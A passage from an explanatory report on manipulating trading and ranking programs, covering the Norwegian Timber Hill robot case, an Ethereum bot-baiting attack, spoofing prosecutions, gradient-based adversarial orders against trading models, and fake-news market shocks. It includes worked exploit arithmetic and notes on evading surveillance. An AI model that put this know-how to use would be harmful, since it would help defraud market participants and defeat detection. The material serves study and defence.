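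The policy gives Google a clear way to penalize a company that fills its own site with fake rankings. It is harder to apply to a Reddit comment, even though Google lists forum spam as a violation, because lowering the whole forum's rank would punish thousands of honest users. The policy also covers only Google Search, so it doesn't apply to a button that writes to another company's assistant.

After the CCTV broadcast, China's internet regulator began a campaign against misuse of AI, and it later named malicious GEO marketing as a form of data poisoning. The network that Tang and colleagues followed kept publishing but changed its style. Ranking titles fell from 50% of its Bilibili promotions in December 2025 to 18% in September 2026, while titles phrased as a buyer's question became more common. In early September, the bicycle campaign switched within days to articles that called such rankings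 misleading and then explained the brand's "real" standing. Tang and colleagues recommend looking for accounts that copy one another's titles and promote the same clients on the same days, because that pattern persisted when the wording changed.

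## Two day traders and Timber Hill's trading robot

Someone who posts a fake rating or plants an article loses little if it fails. Trading programs respond to orders and trades, so anyone who wants to steer one usually has to buy or sell something and may lose money. Two Norwegian day traders, Svend Egil Larsen and Peder Veiby, took that risk between November 2007 and March 2008 and made money from a robot that traded shares on the Oslo stock exchange. They did not know each other and found the same weakness separately.

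This was an in-the-wild attack with unusually good evidence. The case went through three courts, and by the time of the appeal the traders disputed only whether they had broken the law, not what they had done. Norway's Supreme Court describes the trades step by step in its judgment of 2 May 2012 (Norges Høyesterett, 2012, HR-2012-00919-A).

### A price that moved after every trade

The robot belonged to Timber Hill, a firm that specialised in automated trading. It worked as a market maker, offering to buy and sell the same share and earning the difference between the two prices. After each trade it replaced its orders, raising both prices if somebody had bought from it and lowering both if somebody had sold to it.

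Moving prices after a trade is sensible, because a buyer may know good news about the company. A purchase of 10,000 shares is much better evidence of good news than a purchase of ten, but Timber Hill's robot moved its prices regardless of the size of the trade, even if the buyer had taken only a fraction of the shares on offer.

The court describes the robot as pre-programmed and never describes it as learning from data. Its rule stayed the same for months, so what the traders worked out about it one day still applied the next.

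The traders worked out how the robot behaved by watching its orders and trading with it. "After acting against it a few times, you see how it behaves," Larsen told a Norwegian newspaper, according to Information Age. A few trades were enough because the traders only had to learn how far two prices moved after a trade. If a purchase of 1,000 shares raised both prices by half a krone and a later purchase of ten shares did the same, that would suggest that size didn't matter, and a couple more small trades would confirm it. A black-box attack on an image classifier, by comparison, can take thousands of queries.

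Experiments of this kind cost a little money. If the robot buys at 99 and sells at 100, and raises both prices by 0.5 after a purchase, someone who buys ten shares and immediately sells them back loses 5 kroner plus the broker's fees. The traders could see the results clearly, because when a purchase went through, they received confirmation that Timber Hill was the seller, and the robot's new prices appeared in the order book.

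### The three phases

The traders first bought a relatively large number of shares at the robot's ordinary selling price. They then made several small purchases, each at the robot's new, higher price, until its buying price was well above what they had paid for the first shares. Finally, they sold everything back to the robot.

The example below uses invented numbers. The robot starts by offering to buy at 99 and sell at 100, and it moves both prices by 0.5 after each trade.

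| Trade | Trader's cash | Robot's new prices (buys at / sells at) |
|---|---|---|
| Buy 1,000 at 100 | −100,000 | 99.5 / 100.5 |
| Buy 10 at 100.5 | −1,005 | 100 / 101 |
| Buy 10 at 101 | −1,010 | 100.5 / 101.5 |
| Buy 10 at 101.5 | −1,015 | 101 / 102 |
| Buy 10 at 102 | −1,020 | 101.5 / 102.5 |
| Sell 520 at 101.5 | +52,780 | 101 / 102 |
| Sell 520 at 101 | +52,520 | 100.5 / 101.5 |

The trader pays 104,050 kroner and receives 105,300, gaining 1,250 before fees, all of it from the first purchase. The 40 extra shares cost 4,050 kroner and sell for the same amount at the average price of 101.25, so they serve only to raise the price at which the other 1,000 sell.

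The trader needs at least two small purchases to make a profit. With none, the trader would lose 750 kroner, because the robot buys at a lower price than it sells. With one, the loss would be 257.50 kroner, and with two the trader would make 240. The trader also has to resell the shares in few trades, because each sale lowers the price for the next, which is why the last shares the Norwegian traders sold back brought in less than the first.

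A robot that took the size of each trade into account would have been safe from this pattern. If it had moved its prices in proportion to trade size, by 0.5 for every 1,000 shares, the four small purchases would have raised its prices by a total of only 0.02, and the same seven trades would have lost the trader about 655 kroner.

Larsen and Veiby also used the pattern in reverse. They sold a large block of shares, pushed the robot's prices down with several small sales, and bought the shares back for less.

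### Why the shares had to be thinly traded

The charges concerned shares in Hafslund, Wilh. Wilhelmsen and Odfjell, which few people were trading. In a busier share, other people's orders would have interfered. If somebody else had offered shares at 100.2 in the example, the trader's next small purchase would have been from that person, the cheapest seller, and the robot would not have changed its price.

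Other sellers could also have taken the profit. Once the robot bid 101.5 for a share that had just cost 100, any shareholder had a reason to sell. Two such sales before the trader's own would have lowered the robot's buying price to 100.5 and cut the gain from 1,250 kroner to 210. The traders therefore had to finish quickly, and often completed the whole sequence within a few minutes.

These conditions also limited how much the traders could earn from the attack. One trader faced charges for 42 instances and made 243,000 kroner. The other faced charges for 30 and made 156,442. Their gains averaged between 5,000 and 6,000 kroner per instance before brokerage, and some attempts lost money.

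### From the exchange's alarms to the Supreme Court

The pattern set off automatic alarms in the Oslo exchange's surveillance system several times. Staff discussed it repeatedly from December 2007, and in February they assigned somebody to investigate. On 14 March 2008, the head of surveillance halted trading in Odfjell because it had become so heavy and the price so unstable. The charges against one of the traders nevertheless cover the period up to 31 March. The exchange had noticed the attack early, but the faulty rule was in a program run by Timber Hill, not by the exchange.

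In October 2010, the Oslo District Court convicted both men of market manipulation. It gave them suspended prison sentences of 120 and 90 days and ordered them to give up 165,000 and 105,000 kroner. An appeal court acquitted them a year later. The prosecution appealed to the Supreme Court, which upheld the acquittals by three votes to two. Finextra's *Norwegian court acquits day traders in algo cracking case* says the court ruled that the men had acted transparently and that experts regarded such trading as accepted practice. But Judge Webster, who wrote for the majority, reached the conclusion "with doubt".

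Both sides of the court agreed that the trades fitted the legal definition of market manipulation. Norwegian law, which follows a European directive, covers trades that give misleading signals about supply, demand or price, and trades that bring a price to an artificial level. Ordinary speculators try to profit from price swings, but these traders created the swings. Their trades counted as manipulation even though they were real and the artificial prices lasted only minutes. Webster cited a European Court of Justice ruling that an artificial price need not last for any minimum period. In that case, a trader had held a share price down for one second and bought 4,350 shares in that time.

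The judges disagreed about an unwritten exception in Norwegian criminal law for conduct that a statute's wording covers but lawmakers did not mean to punish. Some such exception seems necessary here because the definition is so broad. For example, an investor who splits a large purchase into small orders to avoid driving up the price also misleads the market about demand, but this is not generally considered a crime.

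### What the majority and the minority thought

Webster conceded that the traders had clearly meant to manipulate the price and had no respectable purpose, but the majority gave more weight to other considerations. The court's experts and several market participants considered the method generally acceptable. Much ordinary trading also consists of predicting how others will behave and adapting to it. The traders had given no false information, and the price rises resulted from the way Timber Hill had programmed its robot. The trades also improved the market in one respect, because they led Timber Hill to stop adjusting its prices after every trade.

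The majority also thought the trades could do little harm. The traders were small and mostly bought fewer shares than the robot was offering. The experts said other investors would therefore not have concluded that the share was underpriced, as they might have if somebody had bought everything at the best price. This is in some tension with Webster's earlier statements in the same opinion that only a trained eye would see through the pattern and that the activity could make others believe there was special interest in the shares.

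Webster's last argument applies to automated trading in general. A company may reasonably run a program that other traders can sometimes exploit, because a better program would cost more than the losses. Webster was reluctant to threaten other investors with punishment for adapting to a choice the company made to save money.

Judge Tønder, writing for the minority, found no legitimate reason for the trades, since their only purpose was to create an artificial price and profit from it. Tønder rejected the defence that the two men had revealed a flaw, because they had kept using it until the authorities caught them. In Tønder's view, they should have told the financial regulator and asked whether they could continue. Tønder also gave little weight to opinion in the brokerage industry, because the regulator had not approved the practice. The judge saw no reason to excuse the trades because the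 amounts were small, since one man had traded this way 42 times and the other 30.

The minority rejected the comparison with taking advantage of a bad trader. A person who priced shares like this would soon notice the losses and stop, but the robot would continue until somebody responsible for it noticed, so it produced wrong prices for months. This argument is good for a program with fixed rules, but would be weaker for one that adjusted to its losses.

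Tønder also had some evidence that the effects went beyond Timber Hill. The head of derivatives at DnB NOR Markets, part of a large Norwegian bank, had contacted the exchange several times, and price swings in one of the shares had affected the bank's derivatives. Nobody showed that anyone other than Timber Hill had lost money, but the majority's view that the trades had hardly any wider effect would have been more convincing if the majority had addressed this evidence.

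The ruling concerned two small traders who openly made real purchases, and it was decided by a single vote, so it should not be read as general permission to exploit trading robots.

### Baiting cryptocurrency bots

In a later US case, the traders also learned how trading programs behaved, but they needed a flaw in separate software to profit from that knowledge. Prosecutors accused two brothers, Anton and James Peraire-Bueno, of taking about $25 million from automated traders on Ethereum in April 2023. Ethereum is a blockchain, a public record of cryptocurrency transactions. New transactions normally wait in a public queue until a computer called a validator adds them to the record in a batch called a block.

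The brothers targeted "sandwich" bots. BTC-ECHO's *Ethereum* explains that these programs search the queue for large purchases, buy the same cryptocurrency just before one goes through, and sell it just afterwards at the higher price. The person who placed the original order pays more as a result.

The indictment alleged that the brothers targeted three traders and used bait transactions to learn how the traders' bots traded, according to CoinDesk's *Brothers Accused of $25M Ethereum Exploit as U.S. Reveals Fraud Charges* (2024). The two day traders in Norway had learned how Timber Hill's robot traded in the same way. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Brothers Arrested for Attacking Ethereum Blockchain and Stealing $25M in Cryptocurrency* also alleged that the brothers planned the operation for months.

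A bait trade was an order that the bots would predictably try to sandwich. Flashbots' *Post mortem*, an incident report by the organisation that maintains the software involved, describes bait orders with no limit on how bad the price could be, so a bot could buy heavily ahead of one and still expect it to go through at a higher price. The brothers placed eight of them. In response, the bots spent about $25 million on cryptocurrencies that were hard to resell, according to the indictment as quoted in Blockworks' *DOJ charges 2 brothers tied to $25M attack on MEV bots*.

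The bait alone would have lost the brothers money, because the bots would have completed their sandwiches as usual. To prevent this, the brothers had to see the bots' trades and change what came after them. They used the software flaw to do both.

Most validators let specialised builders choose the transactions and assemble their blocks. An intermediary called a relay keeps a block's contents secret until the validator commits to the block by signing a short summary, the block header. The relay in this case checked that the signature was correct, but not that the header was valid. The brothers' validator signed a header with two essential fields set to zero. The rest of the network rejected the resulting block, but the relay revealed its contents anyway.

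The brothers then built their own block. It kept the bots' purchases but replaced the bait orders with sales of the cryptocurrencies the bots had just bought, according to UA.News' *US court acquits brothers in $25M Ethereum case*. The bots' purchases drove prices up, and the brothers sold at the higher prices. Their validator paid a penalty of 1 ether, then worth about $1,800, as Protos' *$25 million Ethereum MEV exploit puts ‘Code Is Law’ on trial* reports.

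Flashbots released a patch less than eleven hours after the brothers' validator requested the header. A patched relay no longer reveals a block's contents if it failed to publish that block. The patch repaired the flaw but did not change the bots, so the same kind of bait would presumably still work on them. In the Norwegian case, by contrast, the flaw was the pricing rule itself, which only Timber Hill could fix.

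Judge Tønder thought the Norwegian traders should have reported what they found. The Ethereum attacker did report a weakness, though not the one that had made the money. Miller recounts in *Disclosure* that the attacker emailed Ethereum developers about it on 21 April 2023. The relay's logs confirmed that nobody had used the reported weakness.

### A deadlocked jury and an acquittal

Prosecutors charged the brothers with wire fraud and two counts of conspiracy. Wire fraud requires a material misrepresentation, a false statement or signal that matters to the person it deceives. The brothers argued before trial that they could not have known their conduct was criminal, but the court let the case proceed because it needed more facts, according to Bloomberg Law's *MIT Grads Charged in $25 Million Ethereum Heist Must Face Trial* (2025).

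The trial lasted nearly four weeks, though the facts were hardly in dispute. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that one bot operator testified about going to bed with $14 million and waking up with nothing, while the defence called the brothers' strategy aggressive but legitimate. Blockworks' opinion piece *Crypto trials need clearer explanations of DeFi and its rules* describes the prosecution's theory that the brothers had defrauded the bots' owners by posing as an honest validator. The jury could not agree, and the trial ended without a verdict in November 2025.

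On 16 November 2026, Judge Jessica Clarke acquitted both brothers. The law firm Steptoe's *SDNY Crypto-Fraud Acquittal Highlights Limits Of Wire Fraud Statute* (2026) explains that Clarke found no material misrepresentation in either part of the scheme. Placing the bait orders was not a promise about which other transactions would appear beside them. The prosecution also failed to show that a validator's signature was a promise to publish a valid block, since a validator could instead accept the penalty. The two false fields could not have influenced the relay, because it never checked them.

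Clarke distinguished the case from spoofing, which is placing orders with the intention of cancelling them, because regulated exchanges prohibit spoofing and Ethereum had no comparable terms of use. The DeFi Education Fund (2025), an advocacy group for decentralised finance, had drawn the same distinction in a brief supporting the brothers. The argument would not have helped the Norwegian traders, who used a regulated exchange. Their judges also applied a law that prohibits misleading trades even when no one makes a false statement.

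The acquittal closes the case but does not establish that the scheme was lawful in every respect. Clarke wrote that the court was not deciding whether the conduct was moral or "whether it violated uncharged crimes", according to The Jerusalem Post's *US judge acquits MIT-educated brothers in $25 million cryptocurrency heist case*.

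## Spoofing: false orders that mislead trading programs

Larsen and Veiby moved a robot's prices with real purchases, and they lost money when an attempt failed. A spoofer tries to get the same effect without trading, by placing orders and cancelling them before anyone accepts them. This can work because many trading programs use the orders waiting in a market, called the order book, to predict the next price. Spoofing is a form of evasion because the order book is the program's input.

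### Two signals in the order book

Suppose the order book for a share contains an order to buy 100 shares at $10.00 and an order to sell 100 at $10.02. Nothing trades until a buyer accepts $10.02 or a seller accepts $10.00. A program that could predict which will happen first could buy just before the price rises or sell just before it falls.

One signal it can use is the imbalance between the two sides:

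imbalance = (buy volume − sell volume) / (buy volume + sell volume)

The result runs from −1, when only sellers are waiting, to 1, when only buyers are. In this order book it is 0. *Learning the Spoofability of Limit Order Books With Interpretable Probabilistic Neural Networks* (Fabre and Challet, 2025) cites an extensive literature that uses imbalance to predict the next trade or price move.

Another signal is the volume-weighted price, which estimates where between the two quoted prices the share's value lies:

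weighted price = (buy price × sell volume + sell price × buy volume) / (buy volume + sell volume)

The formula multiplies each price by the volume on the opposite side. If many buyers face few sellers, the sellers' shares will probably run out first, so the estimate moves toward the higher price. With 100 shares on each side, the estimate is $10.010.

Now somebody adds an order to buy 900 shares at $10.00, which brings the buy volume to 1,000:

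imbalance = (1,000 − 100) / 1,100 ≈ 0.82

weighted price = (10.00 × 100 + 10.02 × 1,000) / 1,100 ≈ 10.018

Nobody has traded and the best prices are the same as before, but both signals now point to a rise.

### How the spoofer makes money

Suppose the 100 shares on sale at $10.02 belong to the spoofer, who wants to sell them. The spoofer places the false order to buy 900 shares. This leads a trading program to predict a price rise and buy the 100 shares at $10.02, and the spoofer then cancels the false order. The spoofer receives $1,002, instead of the $1,000 from selling immediately to the waiting buyer at $10.00.

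The spoofer can then do the same thing in reverse. A large false sell order makes a price fall look likely, a program sells the spoofer 100 shares at $10.00, and the spoofer can start again. Each round trip earns $2, so the spoofer has to repeat it many times or trade much larger amounts.

The spoofer's main risk is that somebody accepts the false order. If a large investor sells the spoofer 900 shares at $10.00 and the price then falls to $9.98, the spoofer loses $18, which is the profit from nine round trips.

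Fabre and Challet explain that spoofers therefore rarely place false orders at the best price. If the spoofer offers to buy at $9.98 instead, anyone who wants to sell will trade with the buyers at $10.00 first. The imbalance at the best prices stays at 0, but a program can also add up the volume at several prices. If there are 100 shares at each of the five best prices on both sides, a false order for 900 raises the five-price imbalance from 0 to 900/1,900, or about 0.47. This signal is weaker than the 0.82 from the same order at the best price, but the order is much less likely to be filled. India's securities regulator, SEBI, described large, fully visible orders away from the market price in its initial findings against the broker Patel Wealth Advisors.

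### Michael Coscia's decoys

Market makers routinely cancel orders as prices change, so a law against spoofing must distinguish it from ordinary trading. In US futures markets, where people trade contracts to buy or sell something later at an agreed price, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 does this by the trader's intention: it prohibits placing an order while intending to cancel it before it trades.

Michael Coscia was the first person convicted under this rule. In 2011 he used two programs that placed a small genuine order on one side of the market and large orders on the other. The programs cancelled the large orders after a set time, usually a fraction of a second, or earlier if somebody began to accept them or the small order had traded. The programmer testified that Coscia had wanted the large orders to act as a decoy. Coscia made about $1.4 million in roughly three months. A jury convicted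 him in 2015, a judge sentenced him to three years in prison, and an appeals court upheld the conviction in 2017.

The cancellation rules were strong evidence of intent, because an honest buyer does not usually withdraw an order as soon as a seller appears. The trial also provided good evidence that Coscia had misled programs. Employees of high-frequency trading firms, including Citadel, testified for the prosecution, and a person could hardly have reacted to orders that lasted a fraction of a second. The case did not depend on whether the programs had learned from data or followed fixed rules.

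### Navinder Sarao and the flash crash

On 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. At its lowest point, the Dow Jones index was down nearly 1,000 points. Almost five years later, US authorities accused Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in west London, of contributing to this "flash crash".

Sarao traded the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 share index. His program placed several large sell orders a few price steps above the lowest-priced sell order and moved them whenever the market moved, so other traders could see them but were unlikely to trade against them. According to prosecutors, these orders were worth between $170 million and $200 million on the day of the crash and made up 20 to 29% of all visible sell orders. The program changed them more than 19,000 times before Sarao cancelled them.

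Sarao pleaded guilty to wire fraud and spoofing in 2016. In 2020 a judge sentenced him to the time he had already spent in jail and a year of home detention. The plea established that he had spoofed the market, but not how much he had contributed to the crash.

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets, argued that Sarao was significantly responsible for an imbalance in the order book, and that this imbalance was one of the conditions that led to the crash. However, its earlier joint report with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), published in 2010, did not mention him. It focused on a fund company whose program was selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program set its pace by recent trading volume and ignored the price, so it sold faster as the panic increased trading.

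The timing also counts against a large role for Sarao. He switched his program off about a minute before the steepest part of the fall, and he had used similar orders on many other days without causing a crash. The economists Eric Aldrich, Joseph Grundfest and Gregory Laughlin later reconstructed the day from order-book messages and thought it highly unlikely that his spoofing caused the crash. At most, Sarao seems to have added some pressure to a market that was already fragile.

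Sarao's case is weaker evidence than Coscia's about who was deceived. Programs did much of the trading in the E-mini, so some very probably reacted to Sarao's orders. But the charges depended on his intentions and on what the orders did to the market, and prosecutors did not have to show how any particular program responded.

### JPMorgan's 2020 settlement

In September 2020, JPMorgan agreed to pay about $920 million, the largest spoofing penalty up to that time, over spoofing by its traders in precious-metals futures and US Treasury markets. The spoofing lasted about eight years and involved hundreds of thousands of orders. The bank admitted what its traders had done, and prosecutors agreed to drop the criminal charges if the bank kept to the agreement for three years.

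The authorities described the victims as other market participants, a term that covers both people and programs. The settlement is strong evidence that spoofing was common at a large bank, but it does not show which victims were people and which were programs. FastBull reported that the CFTC's separate civil case against two of the traders, Gregg Smith and Michael Nowak, ended in penalties of $200,000 and $150,000 and temporary trading bans.

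### Mingran Wang's hundred-share orders

Mingran Wang, a California day trader, pleaded guilty to securities fraud in June 2026. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2026) reports that Wang spoofed more than 3,000 times between October 2021 and November 2024, with proceeds of about $1.3 million, or roughly $430 each time. Wang faced up to five years in prison, and the court scheduled sentencing for 30 September 2026.

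The complaint by the SEC (2026) sets out the orders second by second. Wang traded American Depositary Receipts, which represent shares in foreign companies, and chose ones that few people were trading. On 23 January 2023, the lowest asking price for receipts of Mabuchi Motor, a Japanese company, was $7.38. Wang offered to sell 100 at $7.33, cancelled the order after four seconds, offered 100 at $7.28, and kept lowering the price. In less than half a minute, the lowest asking price was $7.04.

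Wang then used his wife's account at a different broker to buy 4,400 receipts at $6.865 to $6.87, halfway between the best buying and selling prices. The next morning he used false buy orders to push the best buying price up from $6.65 to as much as $7.00. He sold all 4,400 at $7.15 or slightly more, for a profit of about $1,270.

Each of these false orders was for only 100 receipts, far fewer than Wang traded. Coscia and Sarao used large orders to change the apparent balance of supply and demand, but Wang moved the halfway price directly by offering slightly better prices than anyone else. This works in a market with few other orders because nobody else is offering a price that would hide the change.

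The SEC's account of these two days does not identify the other traders, but two details suggest that some of them were using programs. At one point, Wang's only open sell order was at $7.08, yet the best selling price was $7.04, so somebody else must have followed the price down within seconds and offered to sell for less than Wang. That looks like an automated market maker, and the purchases at the halfway price suggest that the seller was using a formula too. Neither detail proves that a program was involved.

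Wang also kept notes on how to avoid detection. "Most important thing is to hide," he wrote. He planned to vary the size and timing of his trades, switch between securities and accept some losses. Like the musician Michael Smith, who spread fake plays over thousands of songs, Wang had to fool both the market and the people and software looking for fraud.

### Recent cases in bond markets

In July 2025, Britain's Upper Tribunal upheld bans on three former traders at the bank Mizuho International. According to Britain's financial regulator, the FCA, they placed large orders for Italian government bond futures in the summer of 2016 to help smaller, genuine orders. Clifford Chance's *Upper Tribunal decision in Urra Lopez Sheth v FCA* (2025) calls the ruling a rare detailed examination of spoofing by that court. One question before the judge was whether the large orders gave a false or misleading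 signal to other market participants, which can be people or programs.

A spoofer can also place false orders in one market and profit in another. The law firm Orrick (2026) describes a CFTC order against the head of a New York trading desk who allegedly placed false orders, mainly in one type of US Treasury bond future, to affect his positions in related futures and in the bonds themselves. He agreed to pay $200,000 without admitting or denying the findings. Someone who watched only the related markets would have seen genuine orders and no reason for the price to move.

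Some spoofing accusations end without a penalty. In December 2025 the CFTC agreed to dismiss its spoofing case against the energy trading firm Logista and its chief executive, and cannot bring the same claims again, according to A&O Shearman's *CFTC Agrees To Dismiss With Prejudice Spoofing Action Against Energy Trading Firm* (2025).

### Computing false orders with a gradient

These traders designed their false orders by hand. Goldblum, Schwarzschild and colleagues instead calculated false orders with the gradient method used to attack image classifiers (*Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning Systems for High-Frequency Trading*, 2021). They trained models on Nasdaq order books for Ford, General Electric and Nvidia, recorded every hundredth of a second. Each model used one minute of data to predict whether the price ten seconds later would be higher, lower or about the same.

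An image attacker can change any pixel, but a trader cannot delete other people's orders or change their prices. Goldblum and colleagues therefore allowed the attacker only to add whole numbers of shares at the ten best prices on each side of the order book. An added order stayed in the book until a trade occurred at its price, when the simulation counted it as filled. The attacker needed enough money to pay for every order if all of them traded, up to a limit of $100,000.

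The best model for Ford shares was right 36.6% of the time before the attack and about 7% of the time after it, compared with 33.3% for guessing. The false orders needed an average of $24,055 in capital and added only 0.4% to the volume in the order book. Random orders with a budget of over $2 million lowered accuracy by only 3.4 percentage points. It is probably easy to change the predictions of models that barely beat guessing, but the comparison with random orders shows that the placement of the orders mattered far more than their size.

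The same type of model for Nvidia lost only 8.1 points. Nvidia shares cost about $180 at the time, compared with $9 for Ford, and fewer of them traded. Each extra share therefore changed the data by a larger step, and the attacker could not make the fine adjustments needed to follow the gradient.

Goldblum and colleagues call this first attack unrealistic. The attacker knew the victim's model, the correct prediction and the whole minute of data, including orders that had not yet arrived when the attacker placed the first false order. They then tried a more realistic attack, in which the attacker calculates one fixed sequence of orders from old data and uses it on later days against a different model.

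This worked less often, but often enough to be worrying. A sequence of false orders calculated on one neural network for Ford stock also fooled a second network of a different design. The second network gave the attacker's chosen answer in 40.5% of the cases where it had previously given a different, correct answer. The false orders made up about 0.8% of the order book. The second network had resisted the direct attack better than the first, but this apparent strength probably came from gradients that were hard for an attacker to use.

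To make a model predict a fall, the attacker placed sell orders, then buy orders, then more sell orders. Of the two explanations Goldblum and colleagues give, the one that fits their formula better is that the orders create a dip followed by a rise, and the model predicts that the rise will reverse. They also describe the orders as faking downward momentum, but this does not fit, because their formula weights each price by the volume on its own side, so extra sell orders raise the average.

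The estimated cost, under $1 per attack on average, is also less impressive than it sounds, because it excludes fees and comes from replaying a recorded market in which nobody reacts to the false orders. A real attacker wants other traders to react, and their reactions could fill the false orders or move the price the wrong way. The experiment also counted the program's wrong predictions rather than the attacker's profit.

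*Adversarial trading* (Miot, 2021) tested the idea in a simulated market where other participants reacted. A market maker adjusted its prices to the order imbalance, and an attacker placed small orders calculated using a copied model. The market maker's average profit fell to 67% of its normal level. Random orders lowered it to 71%, so most of the damage came from the presence of extra orders in the book, whether or not they were calculated. The attacker lost money in this simulation, while ordinary investors did better than before.

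### One small change to the whole data stream

In *Taking Over the Stock Market* (Nehemya, Mathov and colleagues, 2021), the attacker alters prices on their way to the trading program, without placing any orders. A dishonest or hacked broker could do this, as could someone who intercepts the connection. The real market does not change, so the attack has no trading cost, but the attacker must control the program's data feed, which ordinary traders cannot do.

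The programs read 25 minutes of prices and volumes for large US companies and predicted whether the share price would rise or fall over the next five minutes. Their predictions were correct about two-thirds of the time. The attacker cannot know future prices, so Nehemya and colleagues looked for a single pattern of changes that would work whatever the prices were. They calculated it from 120 samples taken over three days in January 2018 and tested it on the following six weeks.

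The changes averaged about 0.02% of the share price, or less than 4 cents for shares that cost about $141. With the pattern added, the programs predicted a rise in more than 92% of cases on average. Random changes of the same size had almost no effect on how often they predicted a rise. A pattern made for one program worked about as well on the other two, which predicted a rise in 93 to 95% of cases, though all three prepared their data with the same code.

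The 92% should be interpreted knowing that half of the test cases were real rises. A program that always predicted a rise would be right half the time. The attack changed roughly 40 to 44% of predictions, compared with 16 to 18% for random changes. It was least effective in early February 2018, when the market fell sharply.

A program that made a new prediction every minute would read the same price in up to 25 overlapping windows, at a different position in each, so one fixed pattern could not match all of them. Nehemya and colleagues tested separately sampled windows, so their result does not show that an attacker could control a program continuously.

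The simplest defence is to buy the same data from several brokers and compare it. This costs more, and small differences between brokers are normal, but the comparison should expose an altered feed. Retraining the program on altered data was a less attractive defence. When altered data made up 40% of the retraining set, the attack's success rate fell to about 70%, but the program's accuracy on unaltered data also fell, from almost 70% to slightly under 60%.

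Nehemya and colleagues knew of no real attacks on high-frequency programs that rely on signals calculated from past prices and volumes. None of the enforcement cases involved a gradient-based attack either. Coscia and Sarao used simple rules for placing and cancelling orders, and Wang learned by trying out different securities. Gradient attacks on trading models have therefore been shown only offline, whereas hand-designed spoofing led to guilty pleas and a jury trial. A gradient attack on a real market would be hard to recognise, because an exchange sees the orders but not the calculation behind them. But spoofers have made millions without one, so they may have little reason to try.

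### Measuring how easy an order book is to spoof

A surveillance team has to pick out a few dishonest orders among millions that traders cancel for good reasons. Fabre and Challet approach this from the spoofer's side. For each new order, they ask whether it would have been profitable as a false one:

expected gain = expected cost of trading without the false order − expected cost with it

A neural network predicts how the false order's size and distance from the best price will affect the price over the next second. The method uses this prediction to calculate how much the false order raises the chance that a genuine order on the other side will trade, and how likely the false order is to trade by accident.

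With the earlier figures, suppose a false order away from the best price raises the chance of selling 100 shares at $10.02 from 40% to 50%. That is worth 0.10 × $2, or 20 cents. If the order has a 0.5% chance of trading and losing $18, the expected loss is 9 cents, so the method flags it. At the best price, the same order might raise the chance of a sale to 70%, which is worth 60 cents, but with a 5% chance of losing $18, the expected loss is 90 cents, so the method would not flag it.

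Fabre and Challet applied the test to 88.3 million orders from four days of trading on the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. It flagged 31% of the 8.6 million orders worth at least $4,500. The flagged orders could have spoofed the market profitably, but they are not proven cases of spoofing. The data did not identify traders, so Fabre and Challet could not check whether the person behind a flagged order had also traded on the other side. None of the large flagged orders was at the best price, partly because the method counts the risk of an accidental trade against an order.

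They also found that large Bitcoin orders had a clearer effect on predictions for Ether, another cryptocurrency, than large Ether orders had on predictions for Bitcoin. An exchange would therefore need to watch related markets together and know which accounts belong to the same person. The test takes under 100 microseconds per order, which is fast enough for live use.

Detectors that learn from known cases of spoofing have few confirmed cases to learn from. Lin and Yang (2025), in *Detecting Multilevel Manipulation from Limit Order Book via Cascaded Contrastive Representation Learning*, inserted artificial spoofing into one day of real orders for three Nasdaq shares. Their best detector found 95% of it, but only 40% of its alarms were correct. As with fake clicks, that share would fall where spoofing was rarer than in the test. The test also included only spoofing patterns that the researchers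 had inserted, while a spoofer like Wang changes the pattern on purpose.

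## False news and trading programs that read text

Some trading programs read headlines and social media posts as well as prices and orders, so an outsider can influence them without the capital that spoofing requires. An attacker can publish something false, so that a program makes a bad trade even though it reads the text correctly, or alter a true text so that the program misreads it. The most famous real incident involved false news, while the evidence for misreading comes from offline experiments.

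### The hacked Associated Press account

On 23 April 2013, hackers took over the Twitter account of the Associated Press (AP), a US news agency. *Hackers compromise AP Twitter account* (MPR News, 2013) reports that phishing attempts on AP's corporate network preceded the takeover. According to KQED, the hackers posted at 1:07 p.m. New York time: "Breaking: Two explosions in the White House and Barack Obama is injured."

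Dawn's *How a phony tweet and computer trades sank stocks* says the tweet appeared at 1:08 and shares began to fall immediately. In two minutes the Dow Jones index dropped from 14,697 to 14,554, about 1%. Oil also fell, while gold and the dollar rose. AP quickly announced that its account had been hijacked, and prices began to recover, according to the Press Herald. The Dow had regained all its losses by 1:17, according to *Tweeting Triggers Turmoil* (2013), a news story copied on a blog. That is a weak source, but BuzzFeed News' *The AP's Hacked Obama Tweet Moved The Market Over 100 Points* (2013), posted at 1:25, also says the market had fully rebounded.

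The often-repeated figure of $136 billion is the temporary fall in the combined value of the companies in the S&P 500 index. Most shareholders lost nothing, because they did not trade in those ten minutes. Those who sold near the bottom lost money, and the people who bought from them gained.

A group called the Syrian Electronic Army claimed responsibility. In charges unsealed in 2016, the US Department of Justice alleged that one of its members had taken over the account and posted the tweet. Prosecutors indicted two Syrians, Agha and Dardar, in 2018, when both were still at large, according to The Washington Times (2018). A third man, Peter Romar, had pleaded guilty to related crimes. The group said it hacked in support of Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, so it probably acted for political reasons and not to profit from trading.

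### Did programs cause the fall?

Many accounts blame programs that read the tweet and sold shares. The main evidence is speed. In *Fake Tweet Causes Financial Markets To Drop* (Zarroli, 2013), Joe Saluzzi of the brokerage Themis Trading said that high-speed programs were almost certainly responsible and noted that trading firms could buy machine-readable news. Fortune (2013) describes two such services, from Dow Jones and Thomson Reuters, which tagged articles for trading programs to use. Scientific American's *Twitter Twaddle and the Psychology of Crying (Screaming) Wolf* cites a Wall Street Journal report that programs scanning the news had triggered automatic sales.

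The speed of the fall is weaker evidence than it seems, because a person can read twelve words and press a button within seconds, and the fall lasted two or three minutes. Later accounts describe a faster fall. Gambini (2015), in *With One False Tweet, Computer-Based Hack Crash Led to Real Panic*, says the market lost the $136 billion "in seconds".

People also had a good chance of seeing the tweet. Only a month earlier, Bloomberg had added some Twitter feeds to the terminals that professional traders watch. At least one machine-readable news service could not have passed the tweet on. According to a story in Dawn, the service's representative said it left Twitter out because tweets contained too much noise and too little context. Some programs may also have sold because prices were falling, without reading any text.

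In *Fake News, Real Crashes*, Wang and Saxena (2026) say they know of no published estimate of how many text-reading programs took part in the incident. It is strong evidence that a false report from a trusted account can move a market, but weak evidence that these programs did most of the selling.

### How a headline becomes an order

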